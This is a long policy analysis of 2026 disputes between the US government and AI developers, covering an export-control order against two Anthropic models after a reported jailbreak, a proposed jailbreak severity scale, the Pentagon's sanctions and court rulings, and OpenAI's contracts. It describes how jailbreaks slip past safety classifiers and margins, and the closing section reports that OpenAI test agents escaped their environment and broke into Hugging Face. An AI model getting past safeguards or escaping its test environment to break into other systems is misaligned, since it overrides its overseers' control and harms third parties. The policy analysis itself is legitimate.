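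The force met the six companies on 3 December and set the first deadlines. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company agreed that by 31 December it would form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls. By 31 January 2027 it must have "minimum internal standards" for those controls, and will aim to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

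Under these terms, the companies hire the auditors. Each company also sets its own standards, unless the signatories agree on common ones at their meetings. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. An auditor hired on 31 December could spend its first month without minimum standards to check the controls against, and the board committee could hold its first review before the auditor had reported anything.

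## The June 2026 export-control order against two Anthropic models

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off worldwide that evening, and the controls lasted 18 days. President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which has a clause against compulsory licensing of new AI models, ten days before the controls were imposed. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, the administration had never before ordered an AI company to restrict access to a model.

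### Release, shutdown and return

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, which finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic released it only to trusted members of Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that use its models to defend their own systems. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards against hacking. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters, whose report Dawn carried, that the government had helped test Fable 5 and had approved its release.

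Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, soon found a way past some of those safeguards and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about another subject. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

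The two sides disagree about what happened the next day. An official quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said the administration had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull Fable. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down and no details of the threat. According to Fortune (2026), Trump's adviser David Sacks wrote that officials had asked Dario Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had ever refused to fix anything.

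At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees in the United States, could access either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had cut off access for everyone. Lutnick apparently wanted that result. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #3*, he replied "That's the point" when Amodei told him that the order meant the model couldn't stay released.

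Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend. On 26 June Lutnick sent another letter, which allowed "certain trusted partners" to have Mythos 5 (Fortune, 2026). The exemption covered the partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own, according to Tech Policy Press. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the partners were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 stayed offline, but Commerce withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day.

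### The safety margin and the reported jailbreak

Someone checking a hospital's software for flaws to repair asks a model much the same questions as someone planning to attack that software, and classifiers can't separate the two kinds of request perfectly. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company therefore sets its classifiers to block some requests it believes are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this range of requests the safety margin, and it gave Fable 5 a much larger one than any earlier model.

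The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. Suppose that Tern's classifier scores each request for danger from 0 to 100, and that only requests above 80 could do serious harm. The developer blocks everything above 50, leaving a margin of 30 points. If an attacker finds a wording that lowers every score by 20, a harmless request that would have scored 60 gets through, but the classifier still blocks a dangerous one that would have scored 90, because it now scores 70. To get a dangerous request through, the attacker would have to lower its score by more than 30 points. The drawback is that the developer also blocks every harmless request that scores between 50 and 80.

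Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it reaches only into the margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks one dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of them. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said it expected people to find some jailbreaks, and it relied on other defences, such as monitoring, to limit the damage. It also began keeping customers' data for 30 days to investigate attacks.

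Theory supports that expectation. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a proof, published in June 2026 by NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt. If any jailbreak were grounds for withdrawal, no model could stay on sale. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that such a standard would essentially halt new releases by every leading developer.

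Even if some jailbreaks are inevitable, this one may still have been unacceptable, and officials had reason not to take Fable's safeguards on trust. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that by Anthropic's own account the UK AI Security Institute needed only hours to develop a jailbreak that worked in a single exchange, and days to extend it to longer tasks carried out by AI agents. Anthropic maintained that no tester had found a universal jailbreak.

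Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Officials considered this very serious. They told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full hacking abilities of the more powerful model (Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic considered Amazon's result a borderline case, inside the safety margin, that exposed only routine defensive work.

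To support this, Anthropic gave weaker models the same tasks. Several of them, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tested, even the much smaller Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of the exploit. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, also called the order misguided. She appears to be the only outside expert to have read Amazon's paper, but Anthropic showed it to her privately, so she wasn't a reviewer both sides had chosen.

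The comparison is strong evidence about the flaws in Amazon's report, because keeping Fable from foreigners protects nobody from flaws that a Chinese model can already find. It is weaker evidence about the technique, which might have worked on harder targets. Thezvi, who thinks the finding was harmless, proposes trying the technique on real software with an unrepaired flaw that Mythos found and weaker models couldn't, to see whether Fable can then find it. Anthropic reported that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but the tests it described used the flaws that Amazon had already reported.

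Even so, Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. That figure covers only one technique, so it is little guide to what a different jailbreak could do. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, though Anthropic hasn't said how much more often. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8. Moussouris had warned that any attempt to prevent the behaviour would only make the model worse at defence.

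CAISI researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". CAISI had paused publication of its reviews by then, so the public has only Anthropic's summary of the researchers' conclusions.

### A private letter under export-control law

Lutnick acted through the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports of technology with both civilian and military uses. BIS can send a company an "is informed" letter, privately telling it that it needs a licence for certain exports. The requirement applies at once, without public notice and comment. The government has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls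 Directive"*.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter to Anthropic. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used that power. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The order could apply to foreign nationals inside the United States because export law treats giving them controlled technology as an export to their home countries.

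The military intelligence regulation applies to named countries, but the order required a licence for every foreign person everywhere, whatever they wanted the model for, so a Canadian accountant needed the same licence as a Russian intelligence officer. Mayer Brown calls a worldwide requirement on those grounds "without precedent".

Lawyers also doubted that using a model counts as an export. A customer sends Fable a question over the internet and gets an answer, while the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, stay on the servers. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software isn't an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the existing law didn't cover it.

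Commerce might reply that foreign rivals can obtain the technology indirectly by training their own models on Fable's answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. Engineers can likewise work backwards from a finished program to its source code, with great effort, yet the rule on foreign nationals inside the United States exempts finished programs.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more sympathetic. He found the legal framework at least plausible, because a model's answers might count as controlled technology if they contained information needed to build hacking tools. But he wrote this the day before Bloomberg published the letter, in which Lutnick restricted the models as a whole and didn't mention particular answers.

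Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order cancelled, and Commerce withdrew the controls a week later. Anthropic had obeyed the order while publicly disagreeing with it. Lutnick had threatened criminal and civil penalties, a lawsuit could have taken far longer than a negotiation, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so the order was effective whether or not a court would have upheld it.

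### Security, politics and the government's account

Lutnick wrote in the letter that he was acting because of the risk that military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities give this fear a factual basis. The National Security Agency had also been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. The government had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to an earlier Mythos model, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that it had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked, but the episode damaged trust.

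There is also evidence of a political motive. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as further proof that he had been right to exclude the company. In October 2025, Sacks had accused Anthropic of seeking regulation through "fear-mongering". Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on other companies' models with comparable hacking capabilities.

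Officials also seem to have been angry about how Anthropic treated them. One told Fox Business that the company's "recklessness" had led to the controls, and claimed that Anthropic had said Amodei was unreachable at a wellness retreat. A source close to Anthropic denied there was a retreat and said its executives had been in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. How quickly a chief executive can be reached is not relevant to how much risk the company's model poses, although the company's willingness to fix a fault is.

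Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, gave the fullest official account at a House hearing in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he denied the order was based on a phone call and said it rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model." When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said assessing models was CAISI's job. He confirmed that other departments hadn't formally reviewed the letter and said the law didn't require them to.

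This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's report that CAISI thought even the original safeguards were extraordinarily strong. Both could be true if CAISI assessed the model's hacking ability before the order and its safeguards only afterwards, but the government hasn't published either assessment.

Officials were probably genuinely concerned about security. They knew the model was dangerous without its safeguards, and one of Anthropic's investors had told them that someone could get past those safeguards. But that concern doesn't explain why a rival's model that could find the same flaws stayed on sale. The hostility between the government and Anthropic probably made officials more willing to believe the worst interpretation of a disputed finding.

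Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick to ask what technical tests the order was based on, whether Commerce had evaluated all models against the same standard, and who would decide when Anthropic could restore access (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

### What Anthropic agreed to afterwards

When the controls ended, Anthropic made four commitments to the government:

- **Access before release.** For models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, government testers will get early access to both the model and its safeguards, with help from Anthropic's staff.
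- **Faster warnings.** Anthropic will notify officials of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and let them test the safeguards it builds in response.
- **Resources.** It will set up teams to work on the government's priorities and provide computing power for government testing and research.
- **A common standard.** It will work with officials and other developers towards a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

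None of these commitments gives the government a legal right to block a model. Anthropic had worked with government testers for nearly two years, so the first commitment partly extends what it already did. The company still sets its own capability thresholds and designs its own classifiers, but the government now has more control over several decisions that had belonged to the company.

The strictness of safeguards is the clearest example. Anthropic's safeguards were already meant to block the behaviour in Amazon's report, but only as a precaution, and the company didn't think a way around them justified withdrawing the model. After the government objected, Anthropic trained a new classifier to close the gap and accepted more false alarms. Officials also decided who could use Mythos 5 in late June, and the company was still coordinating with them on which other Glasswing partners could regain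 access.

The decision to release a model has also shifted toward the government, although less formally. Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. The clause against licensing in Trump's executive order was supposed to rule out such approval. On the day of the partial restoration, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request, calling this a short-term step. OpenAI was free to refuse, but it had just seen a competitor lose its two best models for two weeks.

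At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could make the next developer cooperate. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the path in the executive order. A developer deciding whether to volunteer Tern for a 30-day review therefore has to consider both the terms of the review and the possibility that BIS might use those tools if it declines.

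### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

Neither side had an agreed way to describe how bad Amazon's finding was. In early July Anthropic published a draft scale, written with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It grades a jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on.
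- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill someone who knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could learn or find the technique.

The scorer adds the four scores to get a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safeguards across many kinds of attack would be CJS-4, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

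People may use their judgement to raise the calculated level, for instance if the jailbreak has no quick fix or has revealed a critical flaw in very widely used software, but they may not lower it. This stops a company from calculating a level of 3 and then arguing for a 2. It doesn't stop the company from choosing low scores in the first place, and much of the scoring is also a matter of judgement.

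Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw discovered in a widely used logging tool and made public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model that month and used it to find Log4Shell when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large and the jailbreak severe. If a jailbroken model finds the same flaw today, the level falls to CJS-0, even though the model has done the same thing, because every scanner now detects Log4Shell and the capability gain is zero.

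A lower score makes sense for Log4Shell, because defenders have had years to repair it. But the score can also fall when nobody has repaired anything. Suppose a jailbreak lets Tern find flaws in hospital software that no other model can find, and a month later a rival releases an unprotected model that finds them too. The jailbreak's score drops to CJS-0, even though the hospitals are in more danger than before. Developers that measure marginal risk have the same problem, because their baseline also shifts.

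If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's finding would probably score zero for capability gain, which would put it at CJS-0, the scale's informational level. The government took two models off the market over that finding. Officials who feared that the technique could reach further might have rated it higher, but the draft has no rule for whose judgement prevails.

### Setting the level at which a government acts

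Anthropic has said it will start putting preliminary defences in place against the worst jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity. The severity scale doesn't specify when a government should step in. That decision depends partly on how much danger the public should accept in return for a useful model.

Developers are poorly placed to do even the grading alone. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) welcome Anthropic's draft but point out that companies have an incentive to understate severity, since they like to advertise how well their models resist attack. Gleave runs an organisation that tests models for several developers, and he reports that they dispute its severity ratings and decide for themselves when to fix a fault. The paper proposes an independent clearinghouse that would grade reports by a common standard and notify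 every affected developer. Software security has had such a body since 1988.

CNAS would have CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on other companies' models and grade it on criteria similar to Anthropic's. The government would then match its response to the grade, from asking for a repair, to limiting access to users with verified identities, to ending public access. Testing other models would have checked Anthropic's main claim directly, possibly before anyone shut Fable down. But the agency had already been urging controls on Anthropic, so it would be grading evidence for an action it wanted. An independent grader would be more credible to both sides.

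The government should choose the level at which it acts and publish it in advance, whoever does the grading. The level is a limit on acceptable risk, and the case for regulators setting such limits applies here too. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could do something like this under existing law by publishing a control that specifies the technical abilities that concern it. Rozenshtein thinks Congress must set the standards and the process if the government is to switch models on and off. Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had himself called for a government power to block dangerous models, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

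A published level shouldn't trigger a shutdown automatically. Resilient Cyber compares such levels to the severity scores for ordinary software flaws. The US cybersecurity agency CISA used to tie federal agencies' repair deadlines to those scores, but stopped because a score doesn't show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or which systems are exposed. Similarly, the same jailbreak is far more dangerous in a model that controls a company's servers than in a customer-service chatbot. A high level could start a short investigation, rather than a shutdown, in which the developer sees the evidence and can respond to it.

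Officials will still need a way to act within hours when an attack is under way. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) criticises the lack of proportionate remedies short of a shutdown. In June the government could have asked Anthropic to block the reported technique within a few days and kept the export order in reserve. Sacks says officials did offer Anthropic the option of fixing the problem, but Anthropic says they demanded that it remove both models within 90 minutes.

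## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use

In February 2026, four months before it acted against Anthropic over safeguards it thought too weak, the US government was in a dispute with the company over limits it thought too strict. The Pentagon, a customer, wanted a contract that let it use Claude, Anthropic's main family of models, for anything lawful. When Anthropic refused, the administration penalised the company, which went much further than looking for another supplier.

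American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the history in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. The department didn't treat those limits as a danger at the time. It cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million.

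That autumn the two sides began discussing a new military platform, and the department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to comply. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for firms tied to foreign adversaries. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits.

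### Surveillance, weapons and who should judge

The Pentagon denied wanting either of the uses that Anthropic prohibited. Its spokesman Sean Parnell, quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, said that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that the department didn't want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. The dispute was therefore mostly about who should set the limits, and the answer may differ between surveillance and autonomous weapons.

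Whether the government should use AI to watch its own citizens is a question of policy. Anthropic argued that AI makes surveillance possible on a scale that existing law wasn't written to address. For example, an agency that can lawfully buy location records from phone apps might once have needed hundreds of analysts to follow a few thousand people, but with Tern it could follow millions. The Pentagon replied that such decisions belong to elected leaders, and Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations.

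The Pentagon is right about who should write the law. If the law on surveillance is out of date, Congress should change it, and a company has no more right to decide the matter than to decide how much risk the public should accept. But Anthropic was only declining to sell a service, and Hegseth told its executives that he had many other vendors who had never raised these concerns. The Pentagon is also part of the executive branch, which limits on surveillance would restrain, so its interpretation of the law shouldn't be final either.

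The limit on weapons depended more on engineering. Anthropic's Dario Amodei told the department that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. He said the proposed limits came from the company's knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that he wasn't second-guessing the military's operations. Such a limit should lapse once a model is reliable enough, but better engineering wouldn't remove the objection to mass surveillance.

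The Pentagon can also claim expertise here. It tests models before it uses them, and it knows the conditions in which soldiers would rely on them. Suppose testers show Tern 10,000 images of civilian vehicles and it mistakes 20 of them for military ones. The developer's engineers may know best why it made those mistakes, while the military may know better how smoke, damaged sensors or enemy decoys would change that error rate. Neither kind of knowledge determines how much risk is acceptable. The government has to decide, under the law of war, whether an error rate of 0.2% is low enough for Tern to fire without a person's approval, and answer for that decision afterwards.

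The Pentagon's best practical argument was that a commander under attack couldn't sensibly wait for a supplier's permission. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. But Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy, and a contract could have set out emergency exceptions in advance.

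### The sanctions and the California rulings

More than an hour before Hegseth's deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, this barred a company that sold boots to the army from using Claude to answer customer emails. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, which led to two court cases.

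More than a hundred corporate customers told Anthropic they were worried about the measures. The company estimated that the measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the presidential order, Hegseth's announcement and one of the two designations on 26 March. She rejected the "Orwellian notion" that the government could brand an American company a potential saboteur for disagreeing with it (Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic* (2026)). Her injunction still allowed the Pentagon to stop using Claude and switch suppliers by lawful means. The government appealed but didn't ask for an emergency stay.

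On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism. The disputed limits had been in place for two years, but officials first suggested they were a security risk after the negotiations became public. In his memorandum justifying the designation, Michael cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown. Yet on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, he emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

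Lin also ruled that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before imposing the sanctions. The law behind this designation, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. In her view, a supplier that openly insists on a contract term doesn't fit that description.

The procedure was also poor. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum that Michael finished one business day after Hegseth announced the result. Under the department's rules, the under secretary for intelligence should have assessed the risk, but Michael, who was also negotiating the contract, did it instead. Hegseth told Congress that no less intrusive measure was available but did not discuss any alternatives. The government conceded that he had no legal basis for barring contractors from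 doing any business with Anthropic.

Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she ruled in favor of several agencies that had taken no part in the measures or had taken only interim steps. She otherwise concluded that the measures were "illegal and baseless".

### Control of a model on military systems

Michael had written that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. If a supplier could do that, the Pentagon would have a serious reason to exclude it, whatever the supplier's motives.

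Anthropic supplies the Pentagon with a version of its model called Claude Gov through other companies' platforms. According to Anthropic's evidence, which the government didn't rebut, the company can't access, alter or shut down the model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems, and can't see what users ask it. A monitoring program scores the prompts for risk, but it can't intervene and Anthropic can't see the scores. To change the model's behaviour, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test before they allow anyone to use it.

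The government changed its argument during the case. On 17 March Michael declared that Anthropic's leaders were "reasonably likely" to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. Government lawyers later said that access to a deployed model wasn't the department's real concern.

The later argument is harder to dismiss, because a developer decides during training what a model will refuse to do. If Anthropic trained a version of Tern to refuse all requests to select targets, military testers would notice within minutes, but they could miss a rarer fault. If the model failed on one request in 5,000, testers who tried 1,000 random requests would miss the fault about 82% of the time. Every supplier's models have this problem, however. The government conceded that Claude's technology was no riskier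 than any other AI model whose workings people can't fully inspect, and it gave no evidence that Anthropic had tampered with anything.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

Hegseth's other designation was under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), which Anthropic had to challenge in a different court, the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit). On 8 April a panel of three judges refused to suspend the designation while they considered the case. MeriTalk reports that they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having courts manage how the military obtains AI during the war with Iran.

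The panel upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The decision depended on the meaning of "manipulate" in FASCSA, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that training Claude not to perform certain tasks was manipulation, and that the law requires no bad motive. Katsas accepted that Anthropic had acted "with noble intentions", as quoted in RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026).

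By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could control Claude Gov after deployment. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that, for the majority, it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. The judges were persuaded that the department had reason to worry because Claude had refused some requests from a government agency and Anthropic had raised questions about the model's use in a military operation overseas.

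Neither incident is strong evidence that Claude would fail in battle. The refusals happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic helped to fix the problem. In the other incident, an Anthropic executive made a remark to a software supplier questioning the use of Claude in the operation, but the company did nothing to stop it. Lin recorded as undisputed that Amodei had told the department, before the sanctions, that Anthropic did not object to that use. The majority deferred to the government much more than Lin did. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority asked only whether Hegseth's judgement was reasonable and resolved ambiguities in the law in the government's favour.

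The two rulings are compatible as interpretations of different statutes, but their findings on motive are harder to reconcile. Lin found that officials had punished Anthropic for its public statements, whereas the majority found that the Pentagon had excluded it for refusing an essential contract term. Lin was reviewing much broader measures, which may explain part of the difference.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes her warning that a contractor must now agree to the secretary's demands or risk "being designated a national security threat". She thought Congress meant the law to protect the government from threats such as foreign sabotage, not to cover an American company that openly builds safety limits into its products. Her concern extends beyond these two limits, since every developer trains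 its models to refuse some requests. If the Pentagon wanted Tern to write malware and the developer had trained it to refuse, an official could use the majority's reasoning to call that safeguard a supply-chain risk.

Seventeen former national security officials made a similar point in October, when they asked the full court to reconsider the decision. They argued in their brief that no company could keep a commitment to safety if any safeguard the department disliked might lead to a designation (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*).

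### What remains in force and what the courts left open

The FASCSA designation still keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems and out of contractors' work for the department. Lin's permanent injunction protects Anthropic from the wider measures, so other agencies and contractors' unrelated businesses can use its products. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises defence contractors to treat the restrictions as binding unless a court or the department changes them.

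On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably grant the request because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

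The Pentagon hasn't softened its position. On 20 November Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply-chain risk, and complained that its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development (Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). That seems to conflict with RedState's account of the September decision, in which Anthropic had permitted weapons development. The government's conduct has also been inconsistent. The military used Claude in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, and in April the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, was reportedly deploying Anthropic's Mythos model.

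Neither court ordered the Pentagon to buy from Anthropic. Lin called the Pentagon "undisputedly free" to choose its supplier, and a complete victory for Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit would only let the company compete for contracts again. Neither court decided whether Claude is reliable enough to control a weapon, or whether surveillance law has fallen behind the technology. No court has ruled whether the Defense Production Act could force a developer to supply a model without usage limits, because Hegseth only threatened to use the Act.

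### OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day Trump and Hegseth announced the sanctions. It published parts of the contract the next day and extra wording on surveillance on 2 March. In OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the company claims the same two limits as Anthropic and adds a third, against high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. But it accepted the phrase that Anthropic had refused. The department may use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes", subject to these terms:

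| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies |
| Weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent control of autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control |
| Where the model runs | On the department's systems, through partner companies | Only in the cloud, not on equipment in the field |
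| Safeguards during use | Monitoring that can't intervene and that Anthropic can't see | Safeguards, including classifiers, that OpenAI runs and updates |

OpenAI's limit on weapons is weaker as written, because the department sets the policy on when a person must be in control. OpenAI says its contract refers to current laws and policies, so later changes won't loosen the limits. The published text only partly supports this. It gives a date for the directive that requires the department to test autonomous weapons, but the clause on human control refers to "Department policy" without a date.

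The wording on surveillance is firmer, especially since the March addition, and the department's intelligence agencies can't use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. But the ban covers only "intentional" surveillance and "deliberate" tracking. If Tern built profiles of thousands of Americans mentioned in foreign messages it was analysing, the department could argue that nobody had intended it. Anthropic had similarly warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

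The harshest published criticism came from a competitor, Amodei, who called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in an internal memo that leaked to the press and accused OpenAI and the department of lying about them. His judgement was hardly neutral, since he wrote the memo hours after the Pentagon had said it would cut ties with his company.

OpenAI makes a reasonable case that it can enforce its limits on military use. It argues that other developers weakened their technical safeguards for military customers and relied on usage policies, while it kept "full discretion" over its own safeguards. Because its models run in the cloud, OpenAI can check how the military uses them and block a request. Security-cleared OpenAI staff also work with the Pentagon. Anthropic had stricter written limits but no technical means to enforce them or detect a breach. OpenAI is less convincing when it says that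 cloud-only use rules out fully autonomous weapons, since a drone with a working data link could take instructions from a model in a distant data centre.

This comparison weakens the Pentagon's case against Anthropic. Officials said they feared a supplier that could interfere with a model during an operation. By OpenAI's account, the department then signed a contract under which OpenAI runs its model's safeguards itself and can change them while the military is using the model. The Pentagon probably cared more that OpenAI had agreed to "all lawful purposes" use and Anthropic hadn't. OpenAI told the government that it didn't think Anthropic should be designated a supply-chain risk.

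### "Any lawful use" as a standard contract term

The Pentagon had already made its demand general policy. In a memorandum of 9 January 2026 on AI strategy, Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into every department contract for AI services. A developer can still refuse the provision, but after the D.C. Circuit's ruling, a developer that refuses could lose business with defence contractors as well as with the Pentagon.

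OpenAI's agreement shows that a developer can accept a clause letting the military use its model for all lawful purposes and still control the safeguards. The two terms could conflict if one of OpenAI's classifiers blocked a lawful request during an operation. The department could cite its right to use the model for all lawful purposes, and OpenAI could cite its discretion over the classifier. The clauses that OpenAI has published don't settle which would prevail. OpenAI asked the government to offer the same terms to every developer, and the department planned a working group with AI and cloud companies to discuss privacy and national security.

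## The OpenAI agents' break-in and California's lawsuit

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models and data. OpenAI had decided how to isolate the test, who would watch it and when to stop it. Four months later, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for running such tests without adequate safeguards.

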